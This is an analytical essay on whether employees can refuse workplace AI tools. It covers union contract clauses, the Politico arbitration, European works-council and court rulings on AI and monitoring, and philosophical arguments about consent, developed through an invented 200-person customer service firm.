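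Unions wrote these clauses for electronic monitoring in general, not with AI in mind, but a record of every prompt with the employee's name attached would almost certainly count as monitoring. The clauses meet much of what the GDPR requires for consent. The yearly renewal would also suit the programmer in the study by Kyi and colleagues whose answer depended on how good the tools were, since he could say yes one year and no the next.

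Under these clauses, an employer could still order Carla to use the assistant. If the assistant could not run without recording who typed what, the employer would have to change the software or ask each person for signed consent. The clause with the yearly renewal also bans using monitoring equipment for "general, on-going supervision", so even 200 signatures would not permit scoring people's usage all day.

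A South Korean clause gives the decision to the union. Employers may install surveillance equipment only to prevent accidents, theft and similar dangers, and only after agreeing on the purpose and period with the union. They may not use the records in appraisals or to discipline workers. Under this clause, Carla could not consent or refuse for herself, but she also would not have to tell her manager that she minds. The Canadian version suits Ana better, since she might like a log of her own prompts.

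Euroleague basketball players have an individual right, much like that of baseball players in the United States, to refuse to wear tracking devices at any time. Clubs may never use data from the devices in contract negotiations.

### Withholding a name

Many journalists have a narrower right, to keep their names off stories produced with AI. The newspaper publisher McClatchy uses a "content scaling agent", a tool built on Anthropic's model Claude, to repackage reporters' stories for particular audiences. According to the Columbia Journalism Review's *Fighting the Machine* (2026), how these stories are labeled depends on the local union contract. At the *Centre Daily Times* in Pennsylvania, which has no union, they carry the reporter's name and a note about AI assistance. At the *Sacramento Bee*, whose staff ratified a contract with AI provisions in February 2026, reporters withhold their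 names, and the stories are credited to an editor and the paper's staff.

McClatchy allows an unusually clean comparison because it uses one tool under different contracts. Its chief of staff for local news said the company will put reporters' names on stories made with the tool where no contract forbids it, so reporters' protection comes from the contract, not from the company's goodwill. In Sacramento, reporters can keep their names off these stories but cannot stop the company from building them out of their interviews with, for example, families of people who have died in traffic accidents.

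Using the right can also put workers at a disadvantage. Reporters at the *Idaho Statesman* worry that if they keep their names off AI-generated stories, they will fall behind in page views, which their managers track. Carla has a similar problem with the usage score.

### Sixty days at Politico

The best-documented dispute over an AI clause concerns a contract that gives nobody a right to refuse the technology. Journalists at the American news organisation Politico and its sister publication E&E News ratified the contract, their first, in 2024. Its article on AI begins, "POLITICO may adopt new AI technology" (Washington-Baltimore News Guild, 2024).

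Politico must give the union 60 days' notice of any new AI that will "materially and substantively impact" its members' duties. If the union asks, Politico must bargain in good faith over the effects during that time. If they cannot agree, Politico "may implement its final proposal without further bargaining". The journalists also promised not to strike before the contract ends in January 2027, so they could not back their proposals by stopping work. Even after the 60 days, any AI that assists newsgathering must comply with Politico's ethical standards and "involve human oversight".

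During the Democratic National Convention in August 2024, Politico ran AI-written "Live Summaries". It also introduced the Capitol AI Report-Builder, which let subscribers to its professional service generate 500-word policy reports that cited journalists' articles. The union filed its first grievances that August. Politico used the summaries again for the vice-presidential debate in October, and the dispute went to arbitration.

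The arbitrator ruled for the union on 26 November 2025. According to NewsGuild's *POLITICO journalists win landmark arbitration on AI protections* (2025), he found that Politico had given neither notice nor a chance to bargain over either tool. The summaries had appeared prominently on the home page without human editing, and nobody had corrected their factual errors. No editor had reviewed the reports, which contained "glaring errors" that would not have met newsroom standards.

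According to Techdirt's *Politico’s Union Journalists Win Key Ruling In Battle Against Lazy, Undercooked AI*, a Politico deputy editor-in-chief argued that AI should not have to meet journalists' ethical standards because programmers, not journalists, had made it. (Techdirt is openly hostile to Politico's owners.) The arbitrator thought that AI clearly wins if the goal is speed and accuracy can be sacrificed. If accuracy and accountability are the baseline, he wrote, AI "as used in these instances" cannot yet rival human work. He was judging two products that no editor had checked, so his criticism would not extend to an AI summary that an editor had corrected.

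The arbitrator enforced a procedure and a requirement of human oversight. If Politico had announced the summaries in June 2024, bargained until August without reaching agreement and put an editor in charge of them, it could probably have published them over the union's objections. The ruling also came 15 months after the first grievances, long after the convention and the debate.

After months of talks, Politico agreed in 2026 to shut down the Report-Builder and not to revive the summaries, according to NewsGuild's *POLITICO agrees to shut down both AI tools*. The union could not have demanded this under the 60-day rule, but it had a finding of breach to bargain with, and the company had two embarrassing products to defend. The agreement covers only those two tools, so Politico can introduce others if it gives notice and provides oversight.

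Most accounts of the ruling come from the winning side. But *Politico journalists fight back over AI tools that published ‘glaring errors’* (Ponsford, 2025) prints in full a statement to staff from Politico's chief executive and its global editor-in-chief. They said that they respected the decision, that the company had to adapt quickly, and that it did not plan "on being left behind".

An individual right to refuse, like the screenwriters', would not have helped these journalists, because no one had asked them to use either tool. The software drew on their articles and published errors beside their work. Tamera Sternberger at Yale similarly lost her drafting work because other people used AI. Only a rule about what the employer may introduce can address that kind of harm, and a union is better placed than any one employee to enforce it.

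Video game testers at ZeniMax, which Microsoft owns, have a milder version of the Politico clause. Their union, the Communications Workers of America, announced the terms in December 2023. The company must tell the union when AI may affect its members' work and bargain over the impact on request. It also committed to using AI in ways that add to workers' abilities without harming the workers. A tester could ask the union to raise concerns about a bad tool but could not refuse to use it.

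### What employers will not put in a contract

The journalists' union NewsGuild says in *Guild members are winning strong protections from employer-pushed AI* that American employers must bargain over AI that does its members' work. That is the union's own reading of the law, and the Supreme Court left the question of automation open in 1981. Even if employers must bargain, they may still reject the union's demands.

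In April 2026, the *Columbia Journalism Review* reported that managers at *The New York Times* had struck out or altered most of the union's AI proposals. One would have required human oversight of any use of AI. The paper's editorial principles already forbid generative AI in the newsroom without human guidance and review, so the two sides hardly disagreed about the substance. The company did not want the rule in a contract because it thought changing technology required flexibility. At ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation whose staff held a one-day strike that month, the chief product officer similarly said it was "too soon" to make guarantees in a contract lasting several years.

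The argument has some force against detailed rules, since a contract that lists permitted programs soon goes out of date. It is much weaker against a duty to give notice or keep a person in charge, because neither depends on predicting what the software will do. An employer can also rewrite its own principles at any time, and no arbitrator will hear a complaint that it broke them. Politico's journalists won their complaint because the standard they relied on was in their contract.

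Both employers were more willing to make promises about digital replicas. The *Times* offered provisions against replicating reporters' voices or likenesses without their consent, and ProPublica had promised, though outside the contract, not to make replicas of employees' work. An employer gives up little by promising this, since it can run a newsroom without cloning anyone, just as the firm could run its telephone line. Employers give up much more when they let staff decline a tool that managers want everyone to use.

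### Protection after the fact

Some agreements address the effects of AI without restricting its use. Columbia Journalism Review reported that ABC News management promised not to lay off current employees because of generative AI, to give advance notice, and to negotiate over its impact. The layoff promise, like the longshoremen's deal, excludes workers who joined later.

Politico's contract protected staff who had completed probation from layoffs caused by AI during the contract's first 15 months. After that, anyone who loses a job to new AI gets ten extra weeks of severance pay and first consideration for other posts. These terms are worth having and make replacing people more expensive, but they apply only after the employer has decided to use the AI.

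Eurofound's *Collective bargaining on artificial intelligence at work* (2025) describes Ireland's Public Service Agreement for 2024 to 2026, in which the government and unions promised "cooperation with change" and with technology for delivering services, including AI. An Irish civil servant who objects to an AI assistant may therefore find that her union has promised her cooperation.

Most of the European clauses that Eurofound lists concern information, training and human control. A Danish agreement between the cleaning platform Hilfr and the union 3F goes further by making Hilfr fully responsible for its algorithms' decisions, such as who gets which job, and requiring it to explain and justify them. Cleaners cannot opt out of the algorithms, but they can contest the decisions through Denmark's system for labour disputes. Owens's account of authority would also require an employer that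 gives orders through software to defend those orders when workers contest them.

### The same clauses at the firm

The firm's 200 employees object to different things, and no single clause would satisfy all of them.

| If the firm had | The assistant | The named log | Training on chats or copying a voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The screenwriters' rule | Carla can decline it | She avoids it by not using the assistant | The union hears about some licences |
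| The actors' rule | She must use it | She cannot refuse | She can refuse a copy of her voice |
| The Canadian monitoring clauses | She must use it | She can refuse without reprisal | Training probably needs her consent if the chats count as her personal information |
| Politico's AI article | The union gets 60 days to bargain | The firm may inspect work files | No right to refuse |

The Canadian clauses are the most useful for Carla. Farid might prefer the screenwriters' rule, along with their protection against lower pay for fixing an AI draft. An employer is most likely to accept Politico's version, because it can go ahead with its plan after 60 days.

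### Who has a right to say no

Most workers are not covered by these clauses. Unions represented about 11 per cent of American employees in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and only about 6 per cent of private-sector employees were members. About one in six American journalists, the group with the most disputes over AI, belonged to a union in 2022, according to the Pew Research Center. Technology workers, whom Gallup found to be by far the heaviest daily users of AI, are seldom unionized.

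Europeans are much more likely to work under a collective agreement. According to the OECD, these agreements cover more than nine in ten employees in France, Austria and Belgium and about half in Germany, though fewer than one in five in Poland. But few of them deal with AI. Eurofound cites a December 2024 report by the Friedrich Ebert Stiftung, a German political foundation, based on 31 agreements in European service industries that mention AI and a survey of unions in 32 countries. Only 20 per cent of the unions had an agreement on AI, while 42 per cent were in some kind of talks about it.

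National counts are similarly low. In Spain, 110 of the 1,773 agreements in the 2023 statistics, about 6 per cent, regulated the introduction of new technology, and fewer may have had rules on AI. French researchers found 242 company agreements that mention AI, including some that do so only in connection with training or competition. These figures are two or three years old, and bargaining has surely spread since. They don't show how many agreements include a right to refuse, and none of the European agreements on AI that Eurofound describes lets an individual employee decline a system.

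Individual rights to refuse are concentrated among screenwriters, actors, professional athletes and some Canadian public employees. Most of these people sell something that an employer cannot easily separate from them, such as a face, a body or an authored script. Film and television audiences know many of them by name, and a strike by either the Hollywood writers' or actors' union stops production. Ordinary staff can win such a right too, as the Canadian employees did, but theirs covers monitoring and not the tools they work with.

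Customer service workers have little of this leverage because their replies go out under the firm's name, and customers rarely know or care who wrote them. If the 200 formed a union, they could reasonably hope for a clause on copying voices, and perhaps one that keeps the log out of appraisals. A right to answer customers without the assistant would be much harder to win.

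## Can a collective agreement replace the consent of each employee?

If the 200 staff had elected representatives, the firm could have asked those representatives to agree instead of showing everyone a button. Collective consent is agreement that representatives give on behalf of a workforce and that is meant to replace each person's own consent. In much of Europe, the firm would have dealt with a works council, which represents all the staff of a workplace and can sign a binding works agreement with the employer. If Carla's representatives accept the named log, does her objection to it still count?

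### Why representatives may be better placed to agree

Irish unions argued for collective consent while the EU was still negotiating the GDPR. According to the Irish Congress of Trade Unions' *Guarantee for 'principle of consent' needed in EU data protection regime* (2013), its legal officer, Esther Lynch, wanted a rule "requiring the collective consent of the whole workforce" before an employer collected or used staff data. Employers had lately been asking for lie detector tests, GPS tracking and employees' Facebook passwords. Lynch thought that workers facing such demands without a union could rarely defend their rights.

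EU legislators did not adopt a rule allowing a collective agreement to replace each employee's consent. Consent under the GDPR remained individual, although Article 88 lets member states set more specific rules on employee data, including through collective agreements.

Lynch's argument is still good, because representatives avoid several of the problems with Carla's click. When a works council rejects the log, managers learn that the council objects, not that Carla does. German employers also cannot ordinarily dismiss council members during their term, so members who say no have less to fear than she does.

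Representatives can also find out what they are agreeing to. Ben did not read the firm's screen, and even if he had, he could not have checked how long the supplier keeps his prompts. German law treats an outside expert as necessary when a works council has to assess an AI system, and the employer pays for the expert.

They also have bargaining power. A firm can replace Carla if she leaves, but if it needs the council's signature, it has to offer terms. The council can refuse to let the firm train a model on anyone's chats, which Carla could not prevent by refusing alone.

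All of this makes collective consent freer and better informed than 200 individual clicks, but it doesn't show that the representatives were entitled to consent for the employees. That problem hardly arises with individual consent, because Carla's prompts are hers to share or withhold. Lynch's phrase "the whole workforce" doesn't settle the question, since it could mean every employee, most of them, or union officials acting for them. She presumably meant the officials.

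### Who gave them the right to agree?

If Carla authorises her sister to sell her car, her sister's signature counts as Carla's, because Carla chose her and could have changed her mind. A union member is in a similar position, because she joined voluntarily, accepted the union's rules and can leave. But representatives at work usually also represent people who never chose them. An American union represents even the employees who voted against it, and a German works council represents everyone below senior management, including those who did not vote.

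Under Germany's *Works Constitution Act* (Gesetze im Internet, 2001), a workplace with 101 to 200 employees elects a council of seven members. The council can pass a resolution by a majority of the members present, as long as at least half of all members take part. Four members could therefore meet, and three of them could accept the log on behalf of 200 people. The staff have no right to vote on the agreement. In practice more members would attend, but at most seven people would make the decision.

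Newcomers have even less influence. German works councils normally hold elections every four years, most recently in spring 2026. Someone who joined the firm that June usually can't vote until 2030, although the council's agreements applied to them from their first day. Agency workers can vote if the firm uses them for more than three months, but freelancers cannot.

The seventeenth-century English philosopher John Locke argued that a majority may bind a minority because everybody first agreed to form one community. The 200 never made such an agreement. The firm could reply that they accepted the works council by taking the job, but that argument is no better when Farid's colleagues use it than when the firm used it against him.

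Another justification does not depend on consent. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart suggested in 1955 that people who benefit when others follow common rules owe it to those others to follow the rules too. Carla benefits if the council has limited the number of customers she must serve, so perhaps she should accept its compromises too. Robert Nozick replied with a story about neighbours who set up a public address system and take turns entertaining the street for a day. He argued that a man who has enjoyed the programmes does not owe his neighbours a day of his own when his turn comes. Nozick's reply is weak against a rule that barely burdens Carla, such as a common template for replies, but much stronger if the scheme requires her to hand over her prompts.

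The best defence of the representatives compares them with a town council. Residents who opposed a parking scheme have to respect it, though nobody claims that they consented. People who move in later have to respect it too, but they can help to repeal it. Similarly, employees have more reason to obey a works agreement than a notice from the firm, because they can vote out the people who signed the agreement but not their manager. However, a council that can regulate parking cannot authorise its officials to read residents' letters, no matter how large the majority.

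### A vote of 120 to 80

Suppose the council at the firm holds a secret ballot before signing anything. The 200 employees vote first on whether everyone must use the assistant, then on whether usage should count in appraisals. Both proposals pass by 120 to 80.

The firm could probably have ordered everybody to use the assistant without asking, so the 80 who voted against it have not lost a right to refuse. Their colleagues made a decision that a manager would otherwise have made. Carla could vote no without anyone knowing, so the 120 to 80 vote is much better evidence of what the staff think than 200 clicks. If the council used the vote to get a lower target or more training, the 80 are better off than they would have been under the firm's notice.

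The second vote is different because the 120 may be voting for something at the others' expense. Suppose the firm has a yearly bonus fund of 100,000 euros and has always shared it equally, at 500 euros each. Under the scoring scheme, the 120 keen users would get 700 euros each and the other 80 would get 200. This would move 24,000 euros a year from the minority to the majority.

Even without a bonus, the 120 can consent only for their own prompts. Ana's enthusiasm for being scored doesn't justify showing Carla's prompts to a manager. The firm also doesn't need one answer for all 200. It could score nobody, or give volunteers private feedback that stays out of appraisals.

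Under American law, a union has a duty of fair representation, so it may not discriminate against some of the workers it represents or act in bad faith. But courts leave unions a lot of room for ordinary compromises that help some workers more than others, and a scoring scheme could easily pass as one.

So a majority can settle matters that the firm could have decided anyway, or that need a common rule, such as targets and timetables. It should not settle matters in which one person would give up another's claim, most clearly the copying of Farid's voice. Training on old chats and the named log are less clear, but they are more like copying his voice than setting a timetable. The Hollywood actors' union did something similar when it replaced its general agreement to AI dubbing with each actor's own consent.

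Representatives need less authority to refuse than to accept. If the council rejects the log, Ana misses a record of her progress that she would have liked but had no right to make the firm keep, whereas accepting it takes away protection that Carla had. German law goes further and stops employees from waiving their rights under a works agreement unless the council approves. Ana may find this rule annoying, but without it a manager could collect waivers one at a time, and Carla would again be pressed to consent on her own.

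### What German works councils can block

Section 87 of the Works Constitution Act requires an employer to get the works council's agreement before introducing technical equipment intended to monitor employees' conduct or performance. Noerr's *Can the works council act as an employer* explains that the Federal Labour Court requires only that the equipment be *suitable* for monitoring. The firm's assistant meets that test because it stores every prompt under the user's name, even if no manager opens the log.

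If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair makes a decision that replaces the agreement. The council can therefore block the assistant only until the committee rules. Until then, the firm may not lawfully go ahead, and German labour courts generally treat an order that ignores co-determination as not binding on the staff. Carla could probably decline to use the assistant until there was an agreement or a ruling, but that right would come from the council's power and would end when the council signed.

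The first well-known ruling on AI went against a works council. Fingerle and Schubert (2024) report that the employer, a global medical technology manufacturer, let staff use ChatGPT and similar tools voluntarily, through private accounts and at their own expense. It had published guidelines for this on its intranet. The council asked the Hamburg labour court for an injunction to prohibit the use and have the guidelines removed.

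On 16 January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused a works council's request to block employees' use of AI tools. According to Loschelder's *ArbG Hamburg* (2024), it mattered that nobody had to use the tools and that the employer supplied no AI system of its own. The employer could not see what staff typed into their private accounts, so there was no monitoring equipment for the council to block. The council had no veto and did not win a delay.

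The ruling would not help the firm, which supplies the assistant and keeps the log. But it leaves employers a way around the council. An employer can encourage private accounts, let staff pay for them, and count on the time saved when it next sets targets. The Hamburg employees were free to decline, at least formally, as was Dana Greene at Yale.

Councils also have rights over other uses of AI. Covington's *Works council rights in AI implementation projects* (2026) gives the example of software that filters employees when an employer chooses whom to make redundant, which may trigger the council's separate right to approve the selection criteria.

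German councils are much weaker when an employer reorganises the business around AI. Albrecht (2026), in *LAG Köln*, quotes the Cologne appeal court's ruling of 31 August 2026 on a railway company that planned to merge departments and bring in new software modules, which would lead to dismissals and transfers. The council could demand to see the plans, including the AI systems involved, and could negotiate over whether and how the company reorganised. If those talks failed, the company could go ahead without the council's agreement, but would still have to negotiate a plan to compensate the people affected.

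The Cologne council wanted one conciliation committee for both the reorganisation and the AI systems. The court refused because the committee's binding power over the systems would have let one side prevent or force through the reorganisation. The council must first have its hearing on the reorganisation, and can use its stronger rights over the systems the company actually introduces only after that. By then, some of the people who would have used those systems may have lost their jobs.

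### In France, a hearing that the employer must wait for

French employers must consult an elected social and economic committee (CSE) before they introduce new technology. On paper, the employer may proceed even if the committee gives a negative opinion.

A court in Nanterre, near Paris, showed in February 2025 that consultation can delay a rollout. CMS's *Quand le CSE stoppe le déploiement de l’IA* describes the dispute. A company told its committee in January 2024 about new AI applications. The committee asked several times for a formal consultation, but the company answered that it only had to provide information. The committee sued in June. The company opened the consultation in September but was already using the applications, in what it called a test.

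On 14 February 2025 the court decided that this was a first implementation rather than an experiment, and suspended the applications until the consultation ended. Mondaq's *Employers anticipate the need for prior consultation* estimates that consulting a committee takes one month, or two if the committee brings in an expert. This delay is short, but it comes before the employer has organized work around the software, when changes are easiest. A court in Créteil made a similar order in July 2025 but, according to CMS's *L'IA suspendue*, let the company's working groups on the technology continue.

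The Nanterre court ruled on a case closer to Carla's in January 2026. CS Group France wanted two new programs to replace the one in which employees recorded their skills. In September 2025 its central committee asked for a consultation, an expert and a suspension, and the company paused the rollout pending the ruling (Tribunal judiciaire de Nanterre, 2026). The company argued that the old program already used AI, and the judge agreed that the new ones did not do much more. As CMS's *Déploiement de l’IA* explains, the judge still required a consultation because the new programs would cover all employees and feed into their annual appraisals.

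Less than two weeks later, a Paris court decided that another employer did not have to consult its committee about a four-month trial of Microsoft's assistant Copilot, which employees could volunteer to join. CMS's *Copilot 365 n’est pas un projet important* reports the court's view that the effect on their work was very limited and that higher productivity does not in itself endanger anyone's health. CMS adds that the committee could have demanded a consultation if the trial had gone on too long. So an employer that compels its staff less also has to involve their representatives less. That is reasonable as long as employees are really free to refuse, which the committee could find out more easily than the court.

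At the invented firm, the representatives' power would depend on the country and on what the firm does.

| The firm's plan | German works council | French committee |
|---|---|---|
| Staff may use AI through private accounts | No veto and no delay | Probably no hearing |
| Volunteers try the assistant for four months, with a named log | Veto, until the conciliation committee rules | No hearing yet |
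| Everyone must use the assistant, and usage counts in appraisals | Veto, until the conciliation committee rules | Hearing, which delays the rollout |
| The firm merges teams because of AI | Hearing on the merger, then co-determination over any monitoring systems | Hearing |

### What an agreement cannot authorise

An employer may still be breaking the law even if its works council has agreed. The Court of Justice of the EU addressed this in a dispute between a German company and the chairman of its works council.

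In 2017 the company's parent group introduced Workday, an online system for personnel records. The company and the council signed an agreement that let the company load a short list of data for testing, such as names, start dates and work telephone numbers, but barred it from using Workday for appraisals during the test. The English text of the judgment calls this a "works agreement confirming acquiescence", and the German term means that the council tolerates something. The chairman complained that the company had also sent his salary, tax number, marital status and private contact details to its American parent. He argued that invented data would have worked just as well for a test.

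German law allows employers to process staff data on the basis of a collective agreement, and a German court asked how far courts may check such agreements. In *MK v K GmbH* (C-65/23, 19 December 2024), the Court of Justice of the EU answered that the parties have some discretion, but courts must be able to review the agreement without restriction. A works agreement has to satisfy the GDPR's ordinary rules, including the rule that the employer must need the data. National courts must disregard any terms that break these rules.

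The judges accepted that employers and works councils usually know best what a workplace needs, but they worried that the two sides might reach "compromises, on the basis of economic or practical considerations", that weaken the protection of the people concerned. For example, a council might accept the log in return for a promise of no redundancies. Even if the council and most of the staff think this is a good bargain, it doesn't show that the firm needs Carla's prompts.

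The case then returned to Germany, where the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) ruled on 8 May 2025. According to FGvW, the chairman had asked for 3,000 euros. The court awarded him 200 because he had lost control over the data that the company sent beyond the agreed list. Geck and Fiedler explain in *Germany* that he had narrowed his claim at the hearing, so the court never examined whether the agreement itself complied with the GDPR. The court's judgment, *8 AZR 209/21*, also ordered him to pay fourteen-fifteenths of the costs of both appeals and all the costs of the first trial. The case established that a single employee can hold an employer to the limits of a collective agreement, but the chairman probably lost money by bringing it.

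Germany's Federal Labour Court had already set a limit in 2017, when it held that a works agreement could not justify permanently recording and analysing the individual work steps of an insurer's claims handlers throughout their working time. The firm's log is less intrusive because it covers only prompts. But if the firm combined the score with the number of customers each person serves and the time each reply takes, it would have a very similar system.

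An employer with valid individual consent does not also have to show that its interests outweigh the employee's. A works agreement does not remove that requirement, which weakens the case for collective consent. If the usage score is unnecessary, the works council's approval does not change that.

### When the agreement is missing

An Austrian decision covers the opposite situation, in which an employer might have had good reasons but had no agreement. According to CMS's *If a required works agreement is missing* (2026), the employer used a tool called MyHR to collect feedback about supervisors from the people around them and showed the results to managers. The employer had a general works agreement on staff data, but no agreement covered this tool. An employee complained to the Austrian data protection authority.

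The authority found a breach of the GDPR and banned the employer from using the tool until it had a valid works agreement. It held that where a works agreement is compulsory, an employer without one cannot rely on its legitimate interests instead. The decision is final, but it was made at first instance, and CMS hopes the Court of Justice will consider the question.

Austria gives employee representatives more power than Germany or France does. Where a monitoring system affects human dignity, the works council has a veto that no conciliation committee can override. If the agreement has no fixed term, either side can cancel it at any time, so the council can withdraw its agreement much as an individual can withdraw consent. In workplaces without a council, the employer needs each employee's consent. Austrian law comes close to letting collective agreement replace individual consent, but an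 employee without a council has the same reasons to consent that Carla had.

Taken together, the Austrian decision and the Workday judgment make the agreement necessary but not sufficient. An Austrian works council can block an otherwise lawful log by refusing to sign, but its signature cannot make an unlawful log lawful. The signature would therefore be one more condition for the firm to meet and an additional protection for Carla, who could still complain to the authority about anything the council had accepted too readily.

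The Austrian reasoning may not carry over to Germany. CMS's *EuGH* cites a December 2024 ruling by the Hesse appeal court that data protection as such is not subject to co-determination. On that view, a German works council bargains over monitoring, while employees and the authorities enforce the GDPR separately.

### When representatives have real influence

Legal powers do not guarantee a works council much influence. *Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares how works councils at three German information and communications technology companies tried to influence the adoption of AI tools. Because all three councils work under the same Act, any difference in their influence must come from the company, the council or the people it represents.

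Doellgast, an employment researcher at Cornell University, and her co-authors studied several countries and found that negotiations over AI work better where employers cannot easily escape them, where institutions support workers' collective voice, and where unions include people outside the core workforce.

The first condition is a serious problem for the 200. Customer service is easy to move, and a firm that dislikes its council's terms can give the work to a contractor abroad or to one without a council. A veto over the assistant gives employees little protection if the firm can remove their jobs instead, as the Cologne ruling suggests it could after talks. The condition about outsiders also bears on who authorised the representatives, because a council that consults agency staff and the contractor's employees has a better claim to speak for them. Consulting them also makes moving the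 work less attractive to the firm.

The union IG Metall Baden-Württemberg advises works councils to exclude the monitoring of performance and behaviour from the start, because employees fear it more than anything else about AI assistants. A council that followed this advice at the firm would have accepted the assistant without the score. The 120 could then have had their tool without anyone needing to outvote Carla about her prompts.

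More councils are negotiating such terms. In the surveys behind *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace*, a discussion paper from Germany's Weizenbaum Institute, four companies reported a specialised AI agreement in 2024 and 31 did in 2025. These counts give little indication of what the agreements contain.

Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, writes that works councils do their best to reduce the risks of AI but that rules that apply beyond a single company will be indispensable. Klengel directs a labour law institute at a foundation close to the unions, so this is partly a union demand. But it also follows from the Hamburg and Cologne cases, in which the councils ran into limits that better negotiating would not have removed. German employers and unions are unlikely to agree on a remedy soon. *DGB und BDA einigen sich bei KI-Papier nicht auf Mitbestimmung*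 (2026) reports that in December 2026 their national federations reached a joint position on the opportunities of AI but not on co-determination.

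## What could justify compulsory AI at work if consent cannot?

Even a good works agreement is not Carla's own consent, so the firm with 200 customer service workers may defend its mandate on other grounds. It can cite its general right to give instructions, which covers the drafting tool better than it covers the named log. In Europe it can also try to show that each use of data is necessary and proportionate. Carla may still ask why the mandate is fair to her, and the firm has several possible answers that do not depend on her consent.

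### What staff would have agreed to

The firm could argue that Carla would have agreed to the mandate if she had understood the system and been free to refuse it. Doctors reason this way when an unconscious patient arrives with internal bleeding. They operate because waiting would kill her and nearly everyone in her position would want the operation.

Philosophers have based much larger arguments on imagined agreement. John Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their place in it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, he saw this choice as a general agreement by free and equal persons on the basic terms of their cooperation.

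The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that an agreement nobody made cannot bind anybody. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for 100 dollars on Monday, but learned on Tuesday that it was valuable. The fact that he would have accepted 100 dollars on Monday doesn't entitle the buyer to the painting at that price on Wednesday. Dworkin allowed that people's reasons for agreeing to a rule may also show that the rule is fair. In that case the reasons justify the rule, and the imagined agreement adds nothing.

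The objection matters less for the surgeon, whose patient cannot speak. The firm's employees can speak, so a firm confident of their agreement could ask them in a way that lets them refuse. Carla already objects to the log. If the firm overrules her because it imagines she would consent, it is no longer respecting her judgement.

Whether Carla would agree also depends on the options the firm imagines for her. She would accept the log to keep her job, but if she were free and informed, she could presumably choose the assistant without the log, which she prefers. The argument might therefore work for the assistant, but it fails for the log.

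To use hypothetical consent honestly, the firm would have to test whether employees would in fact agree. It could make the log optional for some staff for three months, with no consequences either way, and see how many switch it on. If almost nobody did, it could no longer say that the others would have agreed. Even if nearly everybody did, it still would not have permission from the few who left it off.

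### Rules that nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed that an act is wrong if it breaks rules that nobody could reasonably reject, assuming everyone is looking for rules that others could accept too. We test a rule by comparing the strongest complaint any one person has against it with the strongest complaint any one person has against the alternatives, rather than by predicting what people would choose.

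Suppose a rule lets employers count how often each person uses an AI tool and cut the pay of those who rarely use it. Carla could object that she may lose money even though she serves customers well. Under a rule that banned the count, a manager could object that he had lost a convenient measure, but he could still judge her work by the problems she solves and the complaints customers make. Her objection is stronger than his, so she can reasonably reject the rule that allows the count.

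It is much harder to reject a rule that lets employers choose the software for a job, provided that staff get training and enough time to check its output. Farid might miss writing his own replies. But if every employee could veto the firm's tools, his colleagues would have to work around dozens of individual arrangements, and the quality of a customer's answer might depend on who handled her question.

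Scanlon denies that small gains to many people can add up to outweigh one person's heavy burden. In his example, equipment has fallen on Jones, a technician at a television station, and is giving him painful electric shocks during a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks the station must rescue him even though that would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes, however many millions are watching. On this view, the firm could not justify an exhausting pace for Farid by adding up the seconds it saves thousands of customers.

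Critics reply that the test's result depends entirely on what counts as "reasonably". A manager who thinks employers may read anything typed on company computers will find Carla's complaint unreasonable, while a union official will find it obviously reasonable. The test cannot settle their disagreement, because each already has a view about what employers may do. It does rule out some defences, such as a firm's wish to impress investors with an adoption figure, since no investor has a weighty complaint if the figure is missing. But the firm's managers can also apply the test without consulting Carla and announce that she has no reasonable objection.

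### Benefits to customers, staff and the firm

A manager may argue more simply that the assistant improves the service. At eight customers an hour, the 200 employees send 11,200 replies in a seven-hour day. If the assistant cut the share of wrong replies from 4 per cent to 3, 112 fewer customers a day would get a wrong refund deadline or make a wasted trip. Hospitals require surgeons to wash their hands whether or not the surgeons consent, because a refusal would harm patients. If an employee's refusal to use the assistant harms customers, the firm has a good reason to insist.

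The mandate is harder to justify by its benefits to staff. Hürriyet Daily News reports that 56 per cent of the AI users whom the European Central Bank surveyed in June 2026 said they completed more work, and 47 per cent said the quality of their work was better. Users who got no more done most often blamed the time spent checking and correcting the results.

Workers do not always benefit from getting more done. In *The impact of AI on the workplace*, Milanez (2023) collected nearly 100 case studies from finance and manufacturing in eight countries. AI often relieved people of tedious tasks, but some employers also raised performance targets to get more from the same staff. A survey for *The Growing Use of AI in the Workplace* asked German managers whose companies had become more productive through AI how they had used the gain, and they could give several answers. About 47 per cent said they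 had used it to make work less intense, and 40 per cent to reduce staff.

The firm could also argue that unless everyone uses the assistant, it will lose customers to competitors and all 200 will lose their jobs, so the reluctant few owe it to their colleagues to join in. Most firms have little evidence of such a threat so far. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 per cent over the next three, which would seldom decide whether a firm survives. These are averages, and AI models have improved a great deal since the survey, so a particular call centre may face a real threat, but it should then be able to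 show its staff the figures.

Staff also need to know what the firm expects to happen to their jobs. The executives predicted that AI would cut employment at their firms by 0.7 per cent in three years, while employees expected it to add 0.5 per cent. *The employment impact of AI*, a December 2026 brief from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, draws on surveys in which few firms thought AI had played a major role in staff cuts. The risk seemed larger for early-career and low-skilled workers and for people at large employers. Managers who appeal to saving everyone's jobs mislead staff if they expect to need fewer people.

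Even a large benefit may not justify compulsion, because voluntary use might produce most of it. If the assistant saves effort, many of the 200 will use it anyway. The mandate adds only the gains from reluctant users, who may have the least to gain, such as Farid, who already writes good replies. The firm can answer that some reluctant users are wrong about the tool and would change their minds after a month. That would justify a one-month compulsory trial better than a permanent rule.

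Before ordering everyone to use the assistant, the firm should let volunteers try it and compare their errors with those of colleagues who write without it. If the volunteers' customers get clearly better answers, the firm can extend the tool to the rest of the staff and set a date to review the decision. Better answers would not justify the usage score, because customers benefit from correct replies whether or not employees used the assistant to write them.

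### A right to challenge decisions

The firm can apply all of these tests without hearing from anyone who objects. In *Consent, Contestability, and Unions*, Lindblom (2018) argues that an employer's authority is justified only if employees have a real opportunity to contest its decisions.

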